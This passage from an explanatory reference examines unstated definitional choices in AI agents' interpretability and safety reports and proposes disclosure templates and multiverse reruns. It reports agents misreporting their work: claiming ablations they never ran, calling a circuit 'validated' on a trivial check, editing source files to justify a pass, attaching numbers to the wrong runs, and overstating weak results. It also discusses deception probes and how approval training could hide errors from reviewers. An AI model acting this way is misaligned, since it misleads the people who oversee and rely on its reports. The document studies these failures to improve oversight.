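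The two measures give different figures because the model sees the code for only one of them. To find silent decisions, it compares the code with the prose and checks whether any claim refers to a given action. To measure recall, it has to work out the decision without the code. Suppose a script adjusts for each player's position, height and league, and the report mentions only an adjustment for "player characteristics". The decision isn't silent, because a claim refers to it, but a reader can't tell which characteristics the analyst adjusted for. Vague mentions like this probably explain much of the gap between the two figures.

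Vague mentions may be the larger problem for conceptual assumptions. In the invented audit, the phrase "labelled for deception" refers to the definition of deception without giving it. ForkSCOPE might therefore not count the choice as silent, but a reader would learn no more about the definition than if the agent had left the phrase out.

The silent rate is also a rough estimate. It roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues changed the model that reads the reports from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, and they have not established which rate is more accurate. They also caution that ForkSCOPE recovered the human and agent analyses with different reliability. The finding that humans omitted more therefore rests on 19 teams and may partly reflect that difference. It is still plausible, because human papers elsewhere have similar gaps. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific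 Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) traced 47 of 420 failed reproductions of cancer findings to analyses that the papers and their documentation didn't fully specify.

### Running the code behind interpretability reports

Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence on interpretability. They built MechEvalAgent, an agent that evaluates research by running its code as well as reading its report, and tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability work. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten by replicating published results and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers.

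MechEvalAgent uses a pass-or-fail checklist that covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the researcher justified the key choices, whether a fresh agent can reproduce the findings without seeing the report, and whether the findings extend to new models or inputs. It evaluated each piece of research three times, and an item had to pass every time to count as a pass. One of three human experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, also applied the checklist to each piece, taking 2.2 hours on average.

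The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed, and its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator had only the report, or had the code but could not run it. These limited evaluators also marked too many items as failures, so reading the report alone led them to flag problems without showing them where the problems were.

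Many of the failures were ordinary, such as missing files or code that crashed. The item closest to conceptual assumptions, whether the researcher explicitly justified all key design choices and conclusions, failed in 23% of cases. The clearest examples come from work by AI agents.

| Task | What the code or results contained | What the report gave the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | A correlation score calculated on the first 20 examples | The score, with no mention of the subset |
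| IOI | Attention thresholds chosen without a reason, and a circuit that performed worse than random | A conclusion that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis |
| Unanswerable questions | A circuit whose removal had 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts | A claim that the circuit was important, with no reason for its size |
| Uncertainty | A rule that switched to GPT-2 Medium if another model failed to load | The switch, without the reason |
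| Multilingual instructions | A neuron's support value of +0.13, taken from translation alone | The same value, presented as if it covered the whole task |

The acronym case shows that an omission can be innocent. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only a subset of the data. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72. The full dataset would have made the agent look better, so it had nothing to gain from using the subset or from leaving it out of the report. The human expert noticed no problem.

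Not every row describes a conceptual assumption. The IOI conclusion contradicts the agent's own result, and the +0.13 belongs to a different quantity from the one the report describes. But the attention thresholds and the circuit's size partly determine what "circuit" means in those reports, and readers cannot judge whether other defensible values would have changed the answer.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Tan describes agents that invented findings by claiming to have run ablations when their code contained none. Another agent, working on an IOI-style problem, was supposed to validate its circuit, but its code only checked whether each component appeared on a list of components. This second problem is partly about the meaning of a word, because "validated" meant almost nothing in that report and only someone who opened the code could discover this.

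An agent that checks other agents can also make decisions without reporting them. Bai and colleagues told MechEvalAgent to copy and rerun the original code exactly, but it sometimes ran only certain functions or changed the copy without mentioning it. In early trials it edited the source files to justify a pass. Most of the 20 failures that only humans found concerned interpretation and scope, and conceptual assumptions call for the same kind of judgement. This suggests that running the code is better at exposing a hidden setting than at showing that a report uses a word too broadly.

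These outputs date from early 2026 or before, and agents have improved since, but recent evidence from other sciences suggests that they still often misreport their results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 papers on open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) then examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. Reporting a real figure under the wrong metric misleads readers about what the agent measured.

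Agents differed widely on the same benchmark. The best one, from OpenAI, passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. The judge was also an OpenAI model. In a sample of 30 papers, a second judge based on Claude ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rates.

### How the summary improves the story

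Even a careful report can lose its qualifications when the agent condenses it. Goodfire found its research agents "biased toward optimism". One described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". (F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) Agents also built write-ups around the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. Some treated an implausible 100% accuracy, caused by a bug, as a breakthrough.

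The F1 example contains a definitional choice that is easy to overlook. Using the word "meaningful" requires deciding how high a score must be to count as a signal, but the word doesn't give the threshold. If the summary keeps "meaningful" and drops the 0.5, the reader can't dispute that choice.

Goodfire wrote about agents from the period of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and expected many of these habits to fade as models improved. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives some support for that. It describes two AI research projects in which reviewers read all the code the agents committed and found no significant cheating. The agents began with more marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. These projects show that the bias isn't inevitable, but two are too few to show that it has gone.

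### What researchers discover afterwards

Reports like these reach people who did not watch the work. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers about returning to an agent's finished run. A run could last from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. The participants worked in areas such as language processing, human-computer interaction and neuroscience, and none gave interpretability as their field.

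All 12 struggled to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why. One described "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone five different ways and picked one, as a matter of taste, without saying so. Another discovered by accident that an agent had set the sample size to 20 when it should have been 2,000. A third lost an entire experiment to one incorrect if-statement, and caught the error only because they knew the subject well enough to find the result suspicious.

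Written plans did not solve the problem. They set the overall task but left the agent to decide which hypotheses to prioritize and how to resolve ambiguities. One participant confirmed that an agent had followed its plan but later found an implementation error that affected the result.

We can't tell from the interviews how often this happens, and the most vivid stories are about plain errors. Choices of definition could be harder to catch than errors. A wrong if-statement may produce a number that an expert finds hard to believe, but 14%, 6% and 1.5% are all believable rates of deception, so an expert wouldn't know from the number alone that the definition needs checking.

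### Does training for approval make it worse?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that some mistakes could become harder to find as agents take over more safety research. It warns that the agents' research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even when the agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

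Safety research contains many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some of these tasks are part of work that looks clear-cut. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret a transcript and how to present the results.

Developers train agents partly on human approval. Training discourages the mistakes that reviewers spot but reinforces the ones they miss, because the work still earns approval. The mistakes that survive therefore tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think training selects for it more strongly.

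Unstated definitions could survive review because a reviewer who reads "deception" without a definition will usually supply their own. A reviewer who takes it to mean any false statement and one who takes it to mean deliberate deceit can both approve the same sentence. An explicit definition would give at least one of them something to object to. If reviewers behave like this, training agents on their approval rewards the agents for leaving terms undefined.

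In ForkSCOPE, agents' reports revealed more decisions than human reports did. This is evidence against the simple argument that training for approval mainly teaches agents to leave choices out. For many choices, training may well do the opposite, since a reviewer can see a detailed methods section and reward it.

But Bowkis and colleagues make a claim about which mistakes survive, whereas ForkSCOPE's recall figure counts every decision equally, so a trivial formatting rule in the code has the same weight as the treatment of the middle skin-tone category. An agent could state most of its choices and still omit the few that reviewers never ask about. A better test would reverse both stated and unstated decisions and compare how often each kind changes the conclusion.

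The argument also needs some adjustment to apply to definitions, because it is about errors. An agent that uses the broad meaning of deception has not necessarily made an error, so a reviewer who looks only for errors has no reason to object, even if the people who will act on the report meant something narrower.

### Do copies of an agent make the same choices?

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining many reports. Agents with the same weights, training data and training process may share blind spots, so ten reports that agree can be much weaker evidence than they seem. In their example, ten papers all suggest a model is safe but rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers can be wrong.

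A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra reports. If n estimates are equally precise and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. A shared definition can be worse still, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. If ten agents all adopt the middle definition in the invented audit, they will all report about 6%, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

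Evidence so far suggests that copies of the same agent don't always make the same choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce a survey study whose published text and supplement left out four choices about the sample. Different runs filled these gaps in different defensible ways, and their sample sizes varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. The analyses in ForkSCOPE also diverged at 17 decision points that many of them reached, even though a single model produced 204 of the 223 analyses. Differences in the instructions may explain part of that variation.

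Neither study concerns interpretability, and neither shows whether agents differ as much in how they interpret a word as in how they clean a dataset. Copies of one model could disagree about how to handle missing survey answers and still share the same idea of deception. Models with dissimilar weights can also end up with the same definition if they all train their probes on the same labelled transcripts.

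## Stating assumptions in a fixed template

The agent in the invented audit wrote only that it had used "a probe trained on transcripts labelled for deception". The phrase looks complete, so a reader has little reason to ask how the agent defined deception. A disclosure template is a fixed list of items that every report must cover. If the staff had given the agent a template with a line for "definition of deception", the same omission would have left a blank that even a reader who knows nothing about probes could notice.

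Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, built a small tool on this principle. A language model compares a written explanation of a circuit with a list of guidelines, and marks a guideline as false if the evidence is missing or unclear. They tried the tool on a toy explanation of the IOI circuit. The explanation passed eight checks and failed two, because it didn't cover whether other random seeds would give the same circuit or what happened when components tied during pruning.

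A shared template also makes reports easier to compare. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how neural networks learn group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish a study plan before they see the outcomes, provides some evidence that structure helps. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 plans written on a form with 26 detailed questions and 53 written on a form with little guidance. Coders scored how firmly each plan fixed 29 choices that a researcher could otherwise adjust later, such as how to treat outliers. The structured plans scored higher, with a Cliff's delta of 0.49.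 This means that if one plan of each kind is picked at random, the structured plan is 49 percentage points more likely to score higher than to score lower. Neither form got researchers to fix every choice. The structured plans also went through a review for completeness, so the questions may not account for all of the difference.

### A norm for causal claims

For interpretability itself, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a norm for disclosing identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. They model it on econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect explains early on what would make the claim valid. The norm has five requirements:

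1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
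5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu apply this to the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues that identified the IOI circuit. If the paper had followed the template, its abstract would have made a causal claim based on activation patching. The main text would have listed the assumptions that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues would also have tested at least the first two.

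Other methods need different assumptions. The table below includes causal abstraction, in which researchers match parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm and check that the match holds when they intervene.

| Method | Evidence usually reported | Assumptions behind the causal claim | Why the evidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes after a patch | The circuit includes all causal pathways; patching wakes no dormant ones; the metric reflects the property of interest | The effect may travel through a dormant or parallel pathway |
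| Sparse autoencoders | Activating a feature changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's true features; no feature splits into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing | The feature matters, but the dictionary may still be one of many |
| Causal abstraction | The network scores well for its match with the algorithm | The match survives intervention; the search found a real match | The search can learn a spurious match |
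| Probing with ablation | Behaviour changes after an ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread out, not absent |

Lin and Liu summarise the difference between the evidence and the assumptions as "validation is not identification". They illustrate it with a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, who patched a direction that seemed to carry a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a direction at right angles to it, within the same small subspace, produced the same change, so the original result did not show that the behaviour depended on the first direction.

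### Do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu also audited ten published interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have shown it to be false. Five papers used a validation metric as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so with caveats. The remaining two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept the metric and the assumptions separate.

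Lin and Liu's larger audit of 30 papers also found no sections dedicated to assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers gave a validation metric instead of stating their assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between their two coders.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and a single person coded them. For the larger audit, the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They could not have found a section in the main text, so "0 of 30" describes only abstracts and adds little to the result from the ten full papers.

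The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, here about 42%. Lin and Liu take the low figure as support for their norm, because coders would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. That is plausible, but vague coding rules would produce the same disagreement.

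The six papers with a partial discussion may be the most useful finding. They mentioned some of the assumptions somewhere, but readers had no fixed place to look for the ones left out. The audit covered papers by human researchers, and nobody seems to have run the same audit on agents' reports.

### What the norm leaves out

An agent could follow Lin and Liu's norm fully without defining deception. In the invented audit, "6% of conversations" is a description, not a causal claim, so the norm would only require the agent to say so. If the agent also suppressed the probe's direction and claimed that the direction causes deception, it could list and test the three assumptions for probing without telling the reader what it had counted as deceptive.

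Some of the listed assumptions come close to questions of meaning. To argue that a metric "reflects the causal property of interest", an author almost has to describe the property. But Lin and Liu treat this as a condition to test and don't ask the author to define the property. The assumption that a dictionary matches the model's "true" features has a similar problem. As evidence against it, Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. But the missing features are a problem only for someone who expects a network to have one true set of features.

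*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and presents a checklist whose first item is to define the phenomenon being measured. This item requires a precise, operational definition, a statement of what the definition excludes, and separate measurements for any sub-components. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions (about 37% of all the benchmarks) concerned a contested phenomenon, such as harmlessness. A definition of a contested phenomenon tells readers what the researchers measured, but it may not tell them that other researchers would have measured something else. A template for contested terms therefore also needs a place for alternative definitions.

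### A template for definitional choices

The six-field template below is this reference's own construction, and nobody has tested it. The two filled-in entries are for the invented audit.

| Field | Entry for "deceives" | Entry for "conversations" |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "Deceives", in "the model deceives users in 6% of conversations" | "Conversations", in the same sentence |
| Definition used | The assistant makes at least one statement that it represents as false, for any purpose | A complete transcript, counted once however many deceptive statements it contains |
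| Where it enters the experiment | The instruction to the model that labelled the probe's training transcripts (with file and line) | The script that turns the probe's scores into a rate (with file and line) |
| Nearest rejected alternative | The same, but only if the assistant makes the statement in order to mislead | A single statement |
| Expected effect of switching | The rate falls, because role-play no longer counts, and may drop below the 5% limit | The rate falls to about 0.3% if each deceptive transcript has one deceptive statement in 20. The limit would need rewriting, since it refers to conversations |
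| Who chose | The agent, because the task prompt did not define "deceives users" | The staff, through the wording of the limit |

The staff can see from the entry for "deceives" that the agent chose the definition and that their decision may depend on it. The entry doesn't include the 1.5% figure because the agent has not repeated the analysis under the stricter definition. "Represents as false" and the probe's threshold, which the agent took from the code library, each need their own entry. The threshold's entry should make clear that neither the agent nor the staff evaluated it.

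Published work offers several options for the definition. *AgentDecept* separates three kinds of misleading report and trains a probe for each. Falsification is an explicit claim contradicted by the execution record. Concealment leaves out an important fact the model knew, while implying that the report is complete. Equivocation uses evasive wording about a problem the model had observed. An assistant that only conceals makes no false statement, so the definition in the invented audit would miss it. The gap is easier to see when the definition is written next to these three.

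*The Secret Agenda* (2025) started from a broader definition, which covers output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading or lacks transparency, for example by failing to acknowledge uncertainty. An agent that copied this list would still have to specify whether an output needs one of these properties or all three. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* has a much narrower definition, which requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. This definition would work well as the rejected alternative in the audit because it adds the missing element of purpose.

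The lie-detection probe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) shows why the third field matters. In the training examples, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt either requests a truthful answer or instructs the model to deceive. The probe's working definition of a lie is therefore based on false answers given on instruction, which a reader could not tell from the words "lie detector" alone. The researchers also scored the probe on three other kinds of lying, where data were available, and such results could replace guesses in the field for the effect of switching.

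The file and line matter because agents often attach real numbers to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching an agent's files for a reported number would accept 87 to 95% of such misattributed numbers. Their checker tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. It certified only 23% of the claims it evaluated, but human annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 certified claims they labelled. Naming the run in an entry would leave such a checker less to infer. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a related audit, which compared the function names, parameter values and metrics in an AI-generated article with the source files and found no substantive mismatch. Labelling instructions and thresholds are also text in files, so a program could check most template entries in the same way.

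When the "Who chose" entry names a person, that person may only have accepted the agent's suggestion. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed had an agent that sometimes listed its options with reasons, and the researcher reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time.

### A checklist for research agents

Reporting standards for research agents in general mostly address the separate problem of whether anyone can check the work at all. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, most of them for computational and AI research. It proposed an eight-item checklist and measured how many systems already met five of the items.

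| Item to disclose | Problem it addresses | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Points at which humans step in | Hidden human labour | 88% |
| Code | Runs that nobody can reproduce | 83% |
| Number of attempts and rule for selecting results | Reporting only the best result | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | Runs that nobody can reproduce | 38% |
| Method for checking novelty | Overstated novelty | 38% |
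| Source and strength of baselines | Weak comparisons | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | Systems that approve their own work | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Biased choice of problems | Not measured |

The percentages describe what developers disclosed about their systems, not what agents wrote in individual reports, and Ding and colleagues did not focus on interpretability. The figure for code is the most reliable. A second coder checked ten systems using only abstracts, and the two coders agreed on released materials for 90% of them but on novelty checks and selection rules for only 60%.

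None of the eight items requires an agent to define its terms, so an agent could satisfy the whole checklist and still report 6% without saying what it had counted. If an agent tried three definitions of deception and reported the most convenient one, the item on attempts would at least require it to disclose the other two. Interpretability has no general checklist that researchers could add a definitions item to. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still list established reporting practices among the field's needs.

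### Objections to templates

Language models can fill in any form fluently, so their entries may be boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become performative, and they want guidance to help reviewers tell substantive entries from perfunctory ones. Experience in animal research suggests they are right to worry. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to normal handling or a request for a completed reporting checklist. No manuscript in either group followed the guidelines in full. Of 38 items, only the reporting of animal husbandry improved, from 52.1% to 74.1%. Nobody checked the completed checklists against the manuscripts. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* looked at three submitted checklists and found that some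 marked important information, such as the animals' health, as "not relevant".

Enforcement seems to help. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved after ten Nature journals made a checklist mandatory, and the better preregistrations in Bakker and colleagues' comparison had also gone through a review. A program can reject an agent's form if it has blank fields, but someone also has to compare the entries with the agent's work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 800 runs on scientific tasks and tested two AI judges on 50 of them. The judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the failure patterns that human experts had identified, while the one that could open the files and run the code found 80.7%.

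A more practical objection is that the template could make reports too long. The analyses in ForkSCOPE contained about 18 decisions each, so filling in six fields for each decision would produce more than 100 entries. But most of those decisions don't define a term in the conclusion. Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should cover only minimal requirements, and Hair and colleagues suggest concentrating on a few key items. An agent could report only the decisions that define terms in its headline claim and leave the rest in the log.

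The log still has to be thorough. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how claims about circuits vary across defensible settings. Even when Mahale held the most influential choice, the evaluation metric, constant, two analyses with different settings disagreed 59.4% of the time.

A more serious risk is that agents will invent their reasons after the fact. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model produces an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a case in which researchers forced an agent to accept a premise denying that humans cause climate change. The agent's final answer was functionally identical to its original one, so its stated reasoning apparently did not produce the answer.

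Some evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations helped predict their behaviour and contained information that observers could not get from inputs and outputs alone, although some were highly misleading. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes structured records that agents fill in themselves. It acknowledges that agents may rationalise, but compares the records to doctors' case notes and points out that people can check them. For example, if an agent reports that it ruled out a network fault, a reviewer can look in the log to see whether it ran any network checks.

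The six-field template avoids much of this problem because it has no field for the agent's motives. A reader can check the files for the definition and the place where it enters, and can test the predicted effect of switching. Lin and Liu require reasons for believing an assumption, but a reader can judge those reasons without knowing whether they influenced the agent.

The rejected alternative is the field most open to abuse. An agent may think of an alternative only because the form requires one, which does little harm because the reader still learns that another definition exists. But an agent that has already seen the 6% result could choose a trivial rewording as its alternative and truthfully predict that switching would change nothing. Requiring the agent to fill in this field before it sees any results, and timestamping the entry, would make that harder.

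No template can expose an assumption that nobody has noticed. Haklay and colleagues' attention tool leaves out the marker that opens each text, and an agent that doesn't know this can't list it. Lin and Liu recount a similar case. Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in 2023, and a year later Makelov and colleagues showed how patching a subspace can mislead. A form written in 2022 might well have had no line for that problem. Fixed lists also miss many choices that people could have noticed. In one analysis that Balaji and colleagues cite, they missed about a third of these choices. A template that requires an entry for every important term in a claim is less rigid, but it still depends on someone recognising that a term is open to interpretation.

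This is why Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They propose guidelines that researchers keep revising, like a wiki. When one study exposes a problem, they would add an item for later studies to address. The list would become more useful over time, but reports written before a problem was discovered would still look complete.

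## Rerunning the analysis under other definitions

The template entry for "deceives" in the invented audit contains only a guess about the effect of a stricter definition. To check the guess, the agent would relabel the training transcripts under that definition, retrain the probe and run it on the same 1,000 transcripts. An alternative-definition rerun like this repeats an analysis with one definitional choice changed and everything else held fixed. Here the rerun gives 1.5%, so the staff learn that their decision depends on the definition.

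### From psychology to neural networks

Researchers in many fields use sensitivity analysis, varying a few assumptions to see whether a result holds. Psychologists had a particular reason to go further. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that freedom in how researchers collect, analyse and report data can push the false positive rate far above the nominal 5%. The paper proposed disclosure as the remedy, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers. But a reader who knows which analysis the researchers ran still doesn't know what another reasonable analysis would have found.

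Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable options for each choice in an analysis, then repeat the analysis with every combination of options. Each combination is called a specification.

Their example was a 2013 paper on fertility, religion and politics. Its first study reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. found five points at which the researchers could have prepared the data differently. One was the classification of women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The researchers had counted them as single, but could also have counted them as in a relationship or left them out. The right choice depends on what "single" means, which can't be determined from the data.

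The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, and Steegen et al. removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 120. Only 7 of these produced a significant result, compared with 88 of 210 in the second study. For social attitudes, which the second study also measured, the result depended largely on the definition of "single". The effect was usually significant if the dating women counted as single and usually not if they counted as being in a relationship.

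Steegen et al. recommended "deflating" the multiverse with better theory and measurement. A clearer survey question about relationships would have cut the 120 specifications to 40. Preregistration wouldn't have helped, because it commits researchers to one analysis without showing the results of the others.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method in *Specification Curve*, with three steps. Researchers identify the justified, valid and non-redundant specifications, plot the results, and test them jointly. The plot usually orders the estimates by size, and a panel below marks the options used for each. If every estimate at the low end used the same definition, the reader can quickly see that in the panel.

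A multiverse analysis differs from ordinary sensitivity analysis mainly in scale. According to *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, sensitivity analysis covers a handful of alternatives, while a typical multiverse covers hundreds or thousands. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the method to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithm works best were highly sensitive to the learning rate. None of these examples involves interpretability, but the procedure only requires choices that have alternatives and a way to repeat the analysis.

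Running every combination of five choices with three options each takes 3⁵ = 243 runs. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11, the original plus two alternatives for each choice, but it can miss choices that matter only in combination. In the second fertility study, the definition of a fertile day affected the religion result much more when women who were dating were not counted as being in a relationship.

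The amount of work in a rerun also depends on how early in the analysis the choice is made. An agent can compare the audit's 6% with a new limit without rerunning anything, and a new probe threshold only requires recounting existing scores. A new definition of deception requires new labels and a new probe. An agent with limited resources could therefore try every combination of the late choices and reserve the longer reruns for the definitions in its main claim.

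### Counting changed conclusions

A multiverse analysis in psychology usually produces a range of effect sizes, but the staff in the audit need a yes or no on whether to act before release. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) draws this distinction and looks for the boundaries at which a discrete outcome changes, instead of plotting a distribution of estimates.

Two numbers summarise how discrete conclusions vary. Suppose an agent runs N specifications, and n_c of them lead to conclusion c. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions:

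F = 1 − [Σ n_c(n_c − 1)] / [N(N − 1)], summed over the conclusions c.

The sum counts the ordered pairs that agree, and N(N − 1) counts all ordered pairs. The modal share is the share of specifications that give the most common conclusion:

modal share = (largest n_c) / N.

The audit used three definitions, so N = 3. With the 5% limit, the model is above the limit under two definitions and below it under one, so F = 1 − (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 0.67. The modal share is 2/3, which is also 0.67. With a 1% limit, the model is above the limit under all three definitions, so F = 1 − (3 × 2) / (3 × 2) = 0.

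| What counts as deception | Rate | Against a 5% limit | Against a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 14% | Above | Above |
| A statement the model represents as false | 6% | Above | Above |
| The same, made in order to mislead | 1.5% | Below | Above |
| **Flip rate** | | 0.67 | 0 |
| **Modal share** | | 0.67 | 1 |

A choice is consequential if some defensible alternative changes the conclusion the reader will act on. With the same transcripts, probe and three rates, the definition of deception is consequential for staff with a 5% limit but can be routine for staff with a 1% limit. The agent may make a routine choice alone if it logs it. An agent therefore can't tell which choices are consequential until it knows what decision the report will inform, and any rule for escalating choices to a human must also take that decision into account.

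Both numbers are easy to misread. A modal share of 0.67 doesn't mean that the model has a 67% chance of being above the limit, because the specifications may not be equally likely to be right, and many may share the same assumptions. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, discusses this "illusion of probability". On the stricter reading it describes, any conclusion that a justified specification supports remains possible, even if few specifications support it.

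Averaging the rates is no better. The mean of the three is about 7.2%, which is above the limit but isn't the rate of any kind of deception that the staff might care about. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between reading a multiverse for a summary of the results (estimate-centric) and reading it for how the results depend on the choices (specification-centric). It reports that scholars tend to favour the specification-centric reading but that the usual plots don't support it well. That reading is clearly better for conceptual assumptions, because staff who know that the answer changes only when they require an intention to mislead can decide whether to require it.

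Researchers can disagree about which specifications to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two research groups that ran specification curve analyses on the same datasets to study teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small, and the other found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. An agent that both proposes and runs the alternatives can likewise influence the result through its choice of specifications.

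### Thousands of analyses of one circuit

Mahale ran the largest test of this kind in interpretability, on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that describes, among other things, the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description of a circuit.

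A circuit-discovery tool ranks the network's connections by their importance to the task, and the analyst then keeps enough of the top-ranked connections to reach a required score. The analysis varied seven axes across these two stages, with every option taken from a published implementation. The table below also gives the flip rate that remains when the analysts agree on one axis and everything else can still vary.

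| Axis | What the analyst decides | Options | Flip rate with this axis fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit's account of the behaviour | 4 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation operator | What replaces the output of a removed part | 7 | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | Which quantity the tool uses to rank connections | 7 | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | How high the circuit must score | 3 | 0.707 | 0.025 |
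| Corruption | How to alter the prompts used for comparison | 4 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | Which form of the IOI sentences to use | 2 | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 | 0.731 | 0.001 |

One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit reached the required score. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program then wrote a short claim about where each circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in the model's output would have been impossible to separate from variation between circuits.

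The flip rate was 0.732. The most common claim described a distributed circuit in the early layers and came from 41.1% of the specifications, the modal share. The next most common, from 28.5%, contradicted it by describing a sparse circuit in the late layers. If size is ignored, 47.9% of specifications place the circuit in the early layers and 43.6% in the late ones. Even the most lenient version of the standard Mahale had proposed in advance required a modal share of at least 0.80 for a claim to count as fit to file.

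If the analysts agree on only one choice, agreeing on the metric reduces their disagreement the most, but by less than a fifth. Agreeing on the seed makes almost no difference.

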